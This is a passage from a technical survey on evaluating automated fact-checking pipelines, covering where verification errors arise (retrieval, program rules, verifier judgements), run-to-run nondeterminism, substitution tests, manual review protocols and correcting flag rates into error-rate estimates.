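Pavlíček and colleagues give an example from FEVER, the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the Wikipedia sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The verifier's written reasoning was that the claim was false, and it marked the sentence as refuting the claim, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. A program then checked the reply, found no supporting passage for the verdict, and changed it to "not enough information". The final label was wrong even though the search and the reasoning were both right.

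### Following the evidence from store to verdict

To find where such errors arise, Pavlíček and colleagues checked the same 293 claims against small evidence stores and against full collections. The claims came from FEVER, AVeriTeC and FEVER 2.0, a set written to be difficult for fact-checking systems. The small stores held only evidence that the datasets' annotators had recorded, so almost any search would find it. In the full collections, that evidence was mixed with millions of other passages.

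| Claims | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| 100 from FEVER | 46 passages | 20.8 million Wikipedia passages |
| 93 from FEVER 2.0 | 52 passages | The same Wikipedia passages |
| 100 from AVeriTeC | One to ten question-and-answer pairs per claim, written by annotators | 72,768 archived web documents, with a separate collection for each claim |

The verifier was the same in both conditions, a version of Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, and the packet held at most eight passages. For each claim, the researchers followed the recorded evidence through five checks:

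1. Is the evidence in the store? If not, no search can find it.
2. Is it among the candidates, the passages that the search returns? If not, the search missed it.
3. Is it in the packet? If not, the program dropped it when choosing passages.
4. Does the verifier's own verdict match the dataset's label?
5. Does the final label still match after the program has applied its rules?

A claim can have several alternative sets of evidence, each sufficient alone. *Complete recovery* means that every item in at least one set is present:

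$$C_i = \mathbf{1}(\exists A \in \mathcal{A}_i : A \subseteq P_i)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the list of alternative sets for claim $i$, and $P_i$ is the evidence recorded at the stage being checked. $C_i$ is 1 if $P_i$ contains at least one whole set from $\mathcal{A}_i$, and 0 otherwise. Suppose one page proves that Halvorsen played on a film by Dahl, and two other pages prove it only when combined. Finding the first page gives $C_i = 1$, but finding only one of the other two gives $C_i = 0$.

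Complete recovery, like recall of known evidence, counts only the evidence that annotators recorded. The retriever may have found other evidence that is just as good, so incomplete recovery doesn't prove that missing evidence caused the error.

### When the evidence is easy to find

With the small stores, one search put complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had recorded evidence. The system still got 78 of the 293 claims wrong. Sixteen of these were Wikipedia claims that have no recorded evidence and that the datasets label "not enough information". The table shows where the evidence was lost for the other 62. It also gives the results for the full collections.

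| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| The search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The program dropped it from the packet | 2 | 3 |
| The program or the model's reply failed | 4 | 2 |
| All of it reached the packet, but the label was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| **Total** | **62** | **90** |

The most common error with the small stores was a final label of "not enough information" for a claim labeled supported or refuted in the dataset. This happened 34 times, and in 33 cases the packet contained the complete evidence. The verifier output this label in 15 of those 33 cases, and a rule in the program overrode the verifier's verdict in the other 18.

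The 15 abstentions resemble the over-strict verdicts described under entailment mistakes. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as science fiction, but the verifier did not count this as evidence against the claim that it is a horror film. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that the claim came from a satirical or fabricated news source, and the verifier replied that this did not settle whether the event had happened. Checking another claim required dividing one number by another. A language model proposed these explanations and no person validated them, but the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies.

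### Errors caused by the program's rules

The program accepted a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the reply passed four rules:

- **Stance:** the verifier must have marked at least one passage as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- **Coverage:** for "supported", the verifier must report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** if passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence".
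- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call must confirm that the evidence shows who said what and when.

If a verdict failed a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information". This happened 24 times. Ten replacements turned a right answer into a wrong one, five did the reverse, and nine replaced one wrong answer with another.

The attribution rule caused seven of the ten harmful changes. One claim was that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date. The word "declared" triggered the rule, which blocked a correct refutation even though the claim contained no reported speech. In another claim, about revenue going to Nigerian states, the program treated "states" as a verb.

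On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Labeling every claim "refuted" would have scored 66%, because two thirds of the claims in that sample are false. Without a record of the verdicts from before the rules were applied, the drop would have looked like the verifier being too cautious.

These errors matter less in an atomic-fact pipeline with only two labels, where "refuted" and "not enough information" both count as unsupported. The dataset labels 26 of the 33 claims as refuted, so a two-label pipeline would have flagged them correctly. It would have wrongly flagged the other seven. The rules caused two of those errors, and in the remaining five the verifier's own verdict was already not "supported".

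In the Labor Day case, the stance rule would have helped a two-label pipeline by stopping a false claim from passing. The same contradiction between reasoning and verdict occurred in four more of the 33 cases, all on refuted claims. With three labels, taking the verdict from the passages the verifier had marked would be a better repair, and would have given the right answer in all five cases.

### When the evidence is hard to find

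Moving to the full collections lowered the accuracy of a single search from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC.

On the Wikipedia claims, missing evidence explains little of the fall. In both conditions, the system made 27 errors on claims with recorded evidence. The fall came from claims labelled "not enough information", where the number of correct answers dropped from 49 of 65 to 14 of 65. The small stores contained nothing about the subject of 39 of these claims, which made abstaining easy. The whole of Wikipedia contains plenty of related text, and the verifier usually answered "supported" or "refuted" after reading it. Nobody checked whether those answers were justified, so some may be based on evidence the annotators missed.

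On AVeriTeC, the collections lacked many of the web pages that annotators had cited. Every cited page was available for only 39 of 99 claims, and every cited page reached the packet for only six. A page counted as reaching the packet if any passage from it did, even an irrelevant one. The system correctly labelled 23 of the 60 claims with a missing page but only 13 of the 39 with every page available, so missing pages alone don't explain the fall. The form of the evidence also changed, from annotators' answers to raw web text.

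The researchers then tested whether *adaptive search*, in which a model decides what to look for next, could recover the lost accuracy. In one method, the model judged after each search whether the evidence was sufficient. In another, it wrote a list of questions before searching. In a third, an agent chose what to search for and which passages to read.

None recovered the loss. The agent used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. It scored four points higher than a single search on FEVER and six points higher on AVeriTeC, but five points lower on FEVER 2.0, and all three differences were within statistical uncertainty. Its packets contained complete recorded evidence for fewer claims. In a later run, the method that checked for sufficient evidence gained one to four points, far less than the loss.

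The researchers had used all 293 claims while developing the system, so the results may not carry over to new claims. They therefore ran the single search and the agent on 714 unused Wikipedia claims. The single search scored 63% on the FEVER claims and 52% on the FEVER 2.0 claims, close to its earlier results. The agent scored 1.5 points lower overall, with a 95% interval from 5.2 points lower to 2.1 points higher. Every search method in the study used the same 9-billion-parameter model, and a larger model might plan its searches better.

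### Ten verifiers reading the same packets

A *fixed-packet test* gives several verifiers identical evidence, so differences in their labels can't come from the search. Pavlíček and colleagues ran one with ten models from eight families, ranging from 9 to 122 billion parameters.

Of 215 claims that the datasets label as supported or refuted, between 17 and 82 ended as "not enough information", depending on the model. The 9-billion-parameter model from the main study had the fewest, while Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters had 37 and 28. Across all ten models, the verifiers chose 391 of the 476 "not enough information" labels and the rules imposed the other 85.

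The contradiction seen in the Labor Day example appeared in eight of the ten models, 27 times in all. In 19 of those cases, the passages the verifier had marked pointed to the right answer.

Even without the attribution rule, which this test left out, the rules led to four more correct verdicts for one model and fifteen fewer for another. The second model often answered "supported" while reporting that the evidence covered too little of the claim, which triggered the coverage rule. An evaluator who changes the verifier should therefore measure the effect of the rules again.

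Nobody checked whether these packets contained enough evidence. At least seven models abstained on the same 26 claims, perhaps because the claims were hard or because the packets didn't settle them. Without that check, a fixed-packet test can still compare verifiers, but it can't show how many of their abstentions were mistakes.

### Different verdicts on identical requests

Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the single search on the small stores twice. In both runs, the verifier received the same request for each of the 293 claims, but its verdict changed for 20 of them. Seven correct answers became wrong and four wrong answers became correct, so the number of correct answers fell by only three. Accuracy can therefore stay nearly the same even when individual verdicts change.

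These changes can also make one method look better or worse than another. With the small stores, two of the adaptive methods changed whether the answer was correct in 22 cases. In 21 of those, the verifier received the same request as after a single search, so the extra searching couldn't have caused the change.

The researchers had set the model's *temperature* to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next word instead of sampling. They suspected the server's reuse of stored calculations from earlier prompts caused the variation, but did not test this.

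*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates that mechanism in other models. Reusing stored calculations can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes change a word. When the server recalculated every prompt instead, repeated runs matched exactly. With one Qwen model, reuse changed the output in 37% of multi-step tasks at 16-bit precision and 83% at four-bit precision, the format used in the fact-checking study. Each task involved about ten requests, so the rates for a single verdict should be lower. On school maths problems, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net effect on accuracy.

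Processing several requests together can have a similar effect. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) tested this by sending 70 prompts to a model repeatedly. When other requests could affect the calculation, the label varied on five prompts. With a setting that prevents this, all 350 outputs matched those from requests sent one at a time.

Commercial models vary too, and their users can't control the server. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), repeated judgements at temperature zero differed 2.8% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In the medical experiment, on one or two of the prompts, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label five times in one day and a different label the next day. Repeating a test within a day can therefore miss some of the variation.

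*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends running a judging model at least five times and reporting the share of items whose verdict changes between runs. Rerunning the verifier on saved packets gives this figure for a pipeline without repeating the search. An improvement that changes no more labels than a plain rerun may be noise.

### Substitution tests

Tracing works when a dataset already records the evidence for each claim, but newly generated text has no such record. A *substitution test* instead replaces one stage's output with a correct version, reruns the remaining stages and measures how much the result improves.

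In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) used this method on a system that captioned photographs. One component listed words for what was in the picture, a second wrote possible captions, and a third chose the best. Paid online workers corrected each component's output.

| Corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word list | 68.0% |
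| Caption writing | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the word list to matter more than the choice of caption. Corrections could also make a result worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, workers removed the incorrect word "computer" from the list. The caption writer then produced a caption about a person, because it rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable.

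An atomic-fact pipeline allows three substitutions:

- **Perfect claims:** a person corrects the extracted claims against the original response, and the search and verifier run again.
- **Perfect evidence:** a person searches without restrictions and gives the verifier a packet that settles the claim.
- **Human verdict:** a person reads the claim and the packet and decides the label.

Most published tests replace only the retrieved evidence. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave two Llama models the annotators' evidence instead of search results. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across four datasets, and they concluded that retrieval was the main bottleneck.

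This result is compatible with Pavlíček and colleagues' finding, although the two sound like opposites. Moving from small stores to full collections is roughly the same substitution in reverse, and it changed accuracy by a similar 17 to 29 points. Pavlíček and colleagues also counted the errors that remained once the evidence was available. On AVeriTeC, better evidence raised accuracy by 29 points, but 35% of the labels were still wrong.

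Usmanova and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It was right on 81% with no evidence, 38% with search results and 87% with the annotators' evidence. Accuracy was much lower with the poor search results than with no evidence, probably in part because a verifier given irrelevant passages may correctly answer that they are insufficient, which the dataset counts as wrong. The gain from the annotators' evidence may be overstated, since the annotators' answers sometimes state the fact-checker's conclusion.

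None of these datasets contains claims from model-written answers, but *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* uses 1,738 claims from models' answers to Japanese questions. It tests six models under several evidence conditions, from no evidence to the exact passage that the annotators used. The table gives results for two of those models in macro-F1, which weights the three labels equally and has a maximum of 1.

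| Evidence supplied | Llama-3.1-Swallow | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages, including the right passage | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| The right passage only | 0.69 | 0.77 |

When given only the right passage, the six models scored within 0.08 of each other. When they had to find it among several pages, the gap grew to 0.25. A test that supplies only the right passage can therefore miss a verifier's trouble finding the relevant text in the pages it is given.

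The same experiments show why vague claims need rewriting, even though a verifier given the whole response could work out what "there" means. Adding the question and full response to the right passage raised the share of claims that one small model labelled supported from 54% to 93%, apparently because the model treated the response as evidence for the claims taken from it. The two commercial models' results changed much less.

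### How the order changes the attribution

Some errors have more than one cause, so the gain from correcting a stage can depend on which stages the evaluator has already corrected. Suppose a pipeline labels 200 claims and gets 60 wrong. The invented counts below group those errors by what would correct them.

| What corrects the label | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only a better claim | 10 | The extractor invented a detail |
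| Only better evidence | 15 | The proof is on a page that the search missed |
| Only a human verdict | 10 | The verifier misread good evidence |
| Either a better claim or better evidence | 15 | A vague claim made the search fail |
| Both better evidence and a human verdict | 10 | The search missed the proof, and the verifier would have misread it |

Supplying perfect claims first corrects 25 labels: the 10 that needed a better claim and the 15 that either fix would correct. Perfect evidence then corrects 15 more, and human verdicts correct the last 20. Reversing the order changes these counts.

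| Substitution | Gain in the order claims, evidence, verdict | Gain in the order verdict, evidence, claims | Average over all six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect claims | 25 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Perfect evidence | 15 | 40 | 27.5 |
| Human verdict | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| **Total** | **60** | **60** | **60** |

The pipeline and its errors are the same in both orders, but evidence looks like the smallest problem in the first and by far the largest in the second.

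The AVeriTeC results from Pavlíček and colleagues show this effect with real data. Moving from the full collections to the small stores raised accuracy from 36% to 65%, a gain of 29 points, and then removing the rules raised it to 71%, a gain of six. In the other order, removing the rules raises accuracy from 36% to 49%, a gain of 13 points, because the rules lowered accuracy more with the full collections. The better evidence then adds 22 points.

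A fixed order is still common. *DocScope* (2026), a test of how models read long documents, supplies the right pages first, then the relevant regions, then the facts in them. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes the same difficulty in financial forecasting and avoids it by averaging each input's contribution over every possible order. This average, called the Shapley value, is shown in the last column of the invented example. Calculating it for three stages requires results for all eight combinations of corrected and uncorrected stages.

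An evaluator who can improve only one stage needs only the gain from correcting each stage alone. In the invented example, the gains are 25 labels for claims, 30 for evidence and 10 for verdicts. They add up to 65, more than the 60 errors, so they can't be treated as each stage's share of the errors.

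## Manual review of flagged claims

People have to read a sample of the flagged claims to find out which of a pipeline's flags are false and what caused them. Teams that have done this since 2024 report very different results, partly because they gave reviewers different evidence and asked them different questions.

### A review protocol

The following procedure combines the useful parts of those reviews.

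1. Sample flagged claims and passed claims separately, at random, and note how many of each the pipeline produced. Take at most one claim from each response, as Amatya and colleagues did, so that one badly garbled text can't dominate the sample.
2. Mix the two groups together and hide the labels and the verifier's reasoning.
3. Ask the reviewer whether the statement is true. The reviewer sees the claim next to the original response and can search anywhere. The possible answers are "correct", "incorrect", "cannot tell" and "not a factual claim".
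4. Save that answer. Then show the reviewer the label, the evidence packet and the verifier's verdict, and use a fixed sequence of questions to find the cause of any pipeline error.
5. Have a second reviewer do the same independently. A third person can settle disagreements, but keep the original answers.
6. Include some claims whose answers the evaluator already knows, to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.

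The reviewer decides whether a claim is true before looking for the cause of the flag, because an empty evidence packet can make a correct claim look doubtful, and a reviewer who has already read it may stop searching too soon. The reviewer judges the response's own wording rather than the extracted claim. If the response says that Halvorsen recorded in Bergen and the extractor writes "Bergen Cathedral", the subject model made no error.

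When a reviewer finds that a flagged claim is correct, they can identify the cause of the false flag by asking four questions in order. The first question they answer "no" determines the category. Halvorsen's biography has one false flag in each category.

| Question | Cause if the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the atomic claim match the response and make sense alone? | Extraction error | She teaches at the academy "there" |
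| Does the chosen source contain evidence that settles the claim? | Gap in the source | She keeps bees |
| Did enough of that evidence reach the packet? | Retrieval failure | Per Dahl directed the film |
| Did the verifier accept the claim? | Entailment mistake | She played on the soundtrack |

If all four answers are "yes", the program must have changed the verdict after the verifier gave it. Reviewers should answer every question even after a "no", because a claim can have two faults, and correcting only the first would leave the label wrong.

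Reviewers need to ask slightly different questions about incorrect claims that passed. The extractor may have dropped the detail that was wrong, or the packet may have contained a false or irrelevant page that seemed to confirm the claim. If neither happened, the verifier misjudged the evidence, as it did with Halvorsen's prize.

The results should list "cannot tell" verdicts separately. Suppose reviewers examine 100 flagged claims and find 40 correct, 45 incorrect and 15 they can't settle. The artefact share, meaning the share of flagged claims that are actually correct, is then between 40% and 55%. Forcing the reviewers to choose would produce a single figure, but it wouldn't show that 15 of the verdicts were guesses.

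### When reviewers see only the pipeline's evidence

A reviewer who reads only the packet can't detect a retrieval failure. The packet for the claim about Per Dahl contains nothing about the film's director, so this reviewer would agree with the flag. The reviewer would also agree with the flag on the claim about the bees. Of the four false flags in Halvorsen's biography, the reviewer would find only the extraction error and the entailment mistake, and would report an artefact share of two in five instead of four in five.

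The 300-claim audit of VeriScore by Amatya and colleagues had this limitation. They took 50 claims from each of six models, the untrained one and five retrained versions, and balanced the sample between claims VeriScore had accepted and rejected. The two annotators had the prompt, the surrounding sentences and up to ten search results, but they were not allowed to search or use their own knowledge.

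Only 65% of VeriScore's rejections in this audit were correct, and none of the wrong rejections the reviewers found were due to retrieval failures. Reviewers would probably have overturned more rejections if they had been able to search.

The 65% also leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed. Both labeled 261 claims, and they agreed on 203. The other 58 are probably harder than average, and VeriScore may do worse on them.

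Both annotators considered 24 of the entries not to be claims at all. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, for example, VeriScore extracted bare song titles such as "One Moment More" and labelled them supported. Such entries can raise a model's score even though they contain no statement to check, and reviewers who can answer only "correct" or "incorrect" have no sensible way to record them.

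### Forty unsupported steps in REVEAL

An earlier review looked beyond the retrieved evidence. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a dataset of questions that three language models answered step by step. For each factual step, a program retrieved up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, and human annotators judged whether the paragraphs supported the step. The annotators found 38.6% of the factual steps unsupported.

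The researchers then took 40 unsupported steps, ten from each of four question sets. They checked whether each step was true and looked for a cause only if it was.

| Finding | Steps |
|---|---|
| The step was false | 19 |
| True, and the evidence was relevant, but confirming the step took further reasoning or knowledge | 13 |
| True, but the evidence was irrelevant | 6 |
| True, but the step made two claims and the evidence covered only one | 1 |
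| True, but the step said only "Brown", so the search missed the basketball player Jaylen Brown | 1 |

So 21 of the 40 unsupported steps were true. No language model judged them. Even people who read the evidence carefully will flag many true statements if they have only three paragraphs of it.

Jacovi and colleagues estimate that imperfect retrieval explains roughly half of the 40 unsupported steps, although the evidence was irrelevant in only six or seven. The estimate makes sense only if it includes most of the 13 steps that needed further knowledge, such as one that depended on knowing which football teams play in Spain's La Liga. If the rules let a verifier use common knowledge, the evidence for that step was sufficient and the label was an entailment mistake. Otherwise, the evidence lacked a second passage and retrieval failed. Retrieval accounts for about 15% of the 40 steps if common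 knowledge is allowed and 48% if it isn't, so an evaluator has to choose the rule before the review starts.

The sample is small, and a quarter of it came from estimation questions, such as how much water a school uses in a week. Wikipedia rarely contains the answers to these questions, which probably raised the number of true steps without support.

### 606 flags on cardiology answers

The largest review of individual flags is in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026). GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five passages from four European treatment guidelines. The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times.

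The verifier could label a claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, and the pipeline flagged only refuted claims. The audit therefore leaves out claims labeled unverifiable, which is the usual label when the passages lack the needed evidence.

The researchers examined all 606 flags. Many were for the same claims, because the model repeated claims across runs and all four searches checked the same answers. Grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims.

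| Finding | Flags | Distinct claims |
|---|---|---|
| True error: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 (47%) | 59 (37%) |
| Verifier error: the claim agrees with the guidelines | 235 (39%) | 75 (47%) |
| Cross-source: another source confirms the claim and the guidelines don't contradict it | 50 (8%) | 18 (11%) |
| Version mismatch: the claim follows a different version of a guideline | 37 (6%) | 8 (5%) |

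True errors account for the most flags, but verifier errors account for the most distinct claims, because each true error drew 4.8 flags on average and each verifier error only 3.1. True errors made up 56% of the claims flagged under all four searches, compared with 26% of those flagged under just one.

The number of flags is the right count for deciding how far to trust a flag from this system, but a list of the different things that went wrong should count distinct claims, since one persistent mistake can otherwise appear a dozen times. This repetition also means that the 606 flags carry less statistical weight than 606 unrelated ones would.

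The artefact share also depends on whether version mismatches count as the model's errors or the pipeline's. A doctor needs current advice, so it seems reasonable to count outdated claims as the model's errors, which makes the artefact share 47% of flags or 58% of distinct claims. Counting them as the pipeline's errors raises the figures to 53% and 63%.

Most of the true errors were small. Of the 59 distinct ones, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a threshold or a dose, and 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, for example by turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". Only six were citations of part of a guideline for something it didn't contain. In the 2023 review by Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI's errors were often similarly small.

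Masimov and colleagues attribute all 235 flags in the second row to verifier error, but their audit doesn't establish that. The auditors judged each claim against all the guideline sections the researchers had compiled, while the verifier received only five passages. If the search returned a threshold for the wrong group of patients, the verifier may have read the passages correctly and still refuted a correct claim. Two results suggest that this sometimes happened. Restricting the search to the right guideline and section raised the share of flags that were true errors from 47% to 51%. When GPT-5.4 read the same passages as a second judge, it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims. Misleading passages could explain that agreement, but so could mistakes that the two models share, or mistakes by the auditors. Checking whether the passages for each claim contained sufficient evidence would help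 distinguish these explanations.

A practising internist reviewed the 62 distinct claims that the auditors had provisionally labelled true errors, confirmed 59 and moved three to the cross-source group. The internist did not review the claims labelled verifier errors, so the review could lower the number of true errors but not raise it.

The pipeline rewrote the claims it flagged, so a false flag could make a correct claim incorrect. This happened for 15 of the 75 distinct verifier errors.

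### Checking the claims that passed

Masimov and colleagues also sampled 300 claims that the verifier had labelled supported, and GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of them. The internist then judged those 11 and a random 89 of the others for clinical correctness, without seeing either model's verdict.

| Group | Reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed by GPT-5.4 | 11 | 3 |
| Not disputed | 89 | 2 |

Five of the 100 reviewed claims were wrong, but 5% overstates the error rate because disputed claims make up 11% of the reviewed sample and less than 4% of the original 300. Weighting each group by its share of the original 300 lowers the estimate to 3.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.

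All five errors were close to the truth. Two different answers gave the same wrong heart-rate threshold, 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another error was placing a recommendation in the strongest class instead of the second strongest.

The pipeline accepted far more claims than it flagged, so even a 3.2% error rate among accepted claims could mean many missed errors. Masimov and colleagues apply the rate to all 14,274 accepted claims and estimate that about 452 were wrong, with a range from 95 to 963. Only 284 flagged claims were true errors, so the pipeline may have missed more errors than it caught.

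Their sample contained only claims labelled supported. The pipeline also let through unverifiable claims, which may well be wrong more often.

The second judge helped find errors, even though it was often wrong. The internist rejected 27% of the disputed claims and 2% of the others. Reviewers with limited time can find more false passes by reading the disputed claims first, provided they also read a random sample of the rest and weight the two groups as above.

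### When the benchmark's label is wrong

Some reviews examine claims where a pipeline disagrees with a benchmark, and in these cases the benchmark can be wrong. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) examined 135 claims where its fact-checking system did not match the labels in three datasets. The system answers from its model's memory when the model is confident and searches the web when it isn't.

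| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a claim, or unclear or subjective | 33 | The name "Elvis Presley" and nothing else |
| Wrong label in the dataset | 11 | "False" for a claim that local, seasonal food can reduce transport emissions |
| Debatable | 15 | Who brought fortune cookies to San Francisco |
| Wrong or insufficient knowledge | 50 | A web page said the Amazon has over 430 mammal species; the correct number was 427 |
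| Incorrect reasoning | 18 | The verifier overlooked part of a claim or added something to it |
| Over-strict reasoning | 8 | Treating "Word-Cross Puzzle" and "FUN Word-Cross Puzzle" as different games |

The system made no clear mistake in the 59 cases (44%) in the first three rows. Bad claims and wrong labels explained half of the 66 disagreements on FELM-WK, but only eight of 45 on FacTool-QA and three of 24 on BingCheck.

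Of the remaining 76 cases, 50 were problems with knowledge and 26 were problems with reasoning. That ratio doesn't apply directly to an atomic-fact pipeline. In 16 of the knowledge cases, the model relied on something it had misremembered, which should happen less in a pipeline that always searches. Another four needed scientific expertise. Excluding both groups leaves 30 cases of missing or inaccurate evidence and 26 of faulty reasoning.

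Xie and colleagues' reviewers could look beyond the retrieved evidence, since they recognised that a web page gave the wrong number of species. But their 135 cases include both false passes and false flags, so they don't show what share of flags were pipeline artefacts.

Usmanova and colleagues report a similar level of doubt about benchmark labels. They sampled 40 apparent errors by the systems they tested, and two reviewers classified each as a model error, an annotation mistake or a debatable case. Both reviewers put 38% of the sample in the last two groups. One debatable case paired the claim that a protein regulates inflammation with evidence that it "modulates" inflammation.

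However, the reviewers were two language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which agreed on 72% of the cases (chance-corrected agreement of 0.55). Models from the same company may also share blind spots, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. The 38% figure justifies having people check these labels but can't replace that check.

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that label noise alone could explain accuracy differences under about five points on these datasets. That seems a sensible warning, though the exact threshold is based on very few cases.

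### Twenty-five apparent false alarms

A reference label can also be correct but cover less than the verifier checks. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested how well models judge each other's answers by planting errors in source passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages, then judged every answer against the original passages.

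An automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated the planted error. When a judge flagged an answer that had avoided the error, the flag counted as a false alarm, and there were 209 false alarms.

A human reviewer examined 25 of the flags and found no clear false alarms. In 22 cases the judge had caught an error other than the planted one, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one was unclear. One answer avoided a planted error about the SEC, the US financial regulator, but credited the SEC with changes to lease accounting. A judge flagged the answer because the original passages attributed those changes to a different body.

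The finding resembles that of the TriQua review, where nearly half of the apparent false flags pointed to real flaws in the claims. In both cases, scoring the verifier against the existing labels would have understated its accuracy.

This review doesn't establish that judges rarely raise false alarms, because one person reviewed a deliberately chosen sample, and finding none in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12% among such cases. Some of the 22 also depend on a strict reading. Most of the apparent false alarms concerned answers in which the subject model refused or reported a conflict between its sources. Such an answer may describe the altered passages accurately and be wrong only about the originals, which the model was not given.

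The judges' task was also easier than GPT-4.1-mini's cardiology task. The judges received all the original passages, so they didn't depend on a search to find the evidence. They also flagged whole answers, and such a flag is correct if the answer contains any error, whereas a flag on an atomic claim has to be right about that claim.

### How often expert reviewers are wrong

All these reviews treat a person's verdict as the right one. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *DeepFact*, using long research reports written by AI systems. They recruited specialists with PhD-level training in fields such as public health and control theory. Each specialist proposed questions on subjects they had published on, then chose the three resulting reports they felt most confident checking.

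A quarter of the sentences the specialists checked were hidden tests with known answers. One fifth of the tests were supported sentences, each making a narrow claim that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source. The researchers made the rest by altering real sentences to include mistakes that AI systems make, such as a misattributed citation, a reversed cause and effect or a missing qualifier. The specialists knew that some sentences were tests and that full payment depended on passing them.

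The specialists labelled only 60.8% of the test sentences correctly. Rejecting every sentence would have scored 80%, because four fifths were unsupported. Even if the specialists got every supported sentence wrong, they must also have accepted about a quarter of the unsupported ones.

These sentences were much harder to check than a typical atomic claim. Huang and colleagues note that checking one can take hours, whereas a reviewer can usually confirm a cellist's birthplace in minutes. Reviewers should make errors less often on simple claims, but an evaluator can measure those errors in the same way, by changing the city in a few correct claims, mixing the altered claims into the sample and counting how often reviewers miss the mistake.

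A second reviewer doesn't remove the need for such tests, because two people who consult the same unreliable page can agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement between reviewers is more useful for finding gaps in the instructions. In REVEAL, 18% of the answers contained at least one step on which fewer than three of five annotators chose the same label. For factual steps, the most common sources of difficulty were how much general knowledge to apply (26%) and where to draw the line between labels (24%). Clearer instructions could resolve many of these cases.

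Huang and colleagues also had the specialists review disputed labels. When an AI system disagreed with a label, it had to submit evidence, and the specialist decided whether that evidence was better than the reasoning behind the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, the specialists' accuracy on the hidden tests had risen to 90.9%. The researchers conclude that experts are more reliable when they judge a dispute than when they label a claim from scratch. Some of the rise may have come from specialists simply deferring to better systems.

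A review can combine that method with hiding the pipeline's labels by doing the two in turn. Reviewers first answer without seeing the verdict. Where their answer differs from the pipeline's, they then read the evidence on both sides and may change their answer. Recording both answers shows how often reviewers changed their answer after seeing the pipeline's verdict, and the known-answer claims show whether those changes were improvements.

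## Correcting scores and comparing models

An audit of both flagged and passed claims measures the share of a model's errors that the pipeline catches and the share of correct claims that it flags by mistake. An evaluator can use these two rates to estimate the number of errors the model made from the number of flags.

### From flag rate to error rate

Let $e$ be the share of the model's claims that are wrong, $s$ the share of those errors that the pipeline flags, $f$ the share of correct claims that it flags, and $q$ the share of all claims that it flags. Suppose a model makes 10,000 claims and 3,000 are wrong. A pipeline with $s$ = 85% and $f$ = 5% flags 2,550 of the wrong claims and 350 of the 7,000 correct ones, or 2,900 in all. In general,

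$$q = se + f(1-e)$$

Collecting the terms in $e$ gives $q = f + (s-f)e$, and therefore

$$e = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With a flag rate of 29%, this is (0.29 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.30, which is the true error rate.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. They simulated a judge that caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones. The usual 95% confidence interval around the uncorrected score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

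A flag rate alone gives very little information about the true error rate $e$. In the Reddit study, GPT-4o-mini flagged 11.0% of claims. If it caught half of the errors and never flagged a correct claim, $e$ was 22%. If it caught 80% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of correct claims, $e$ was 1.4%. Goyal and colleagues write that the two verifiers' flag rates can't identify the true rate.

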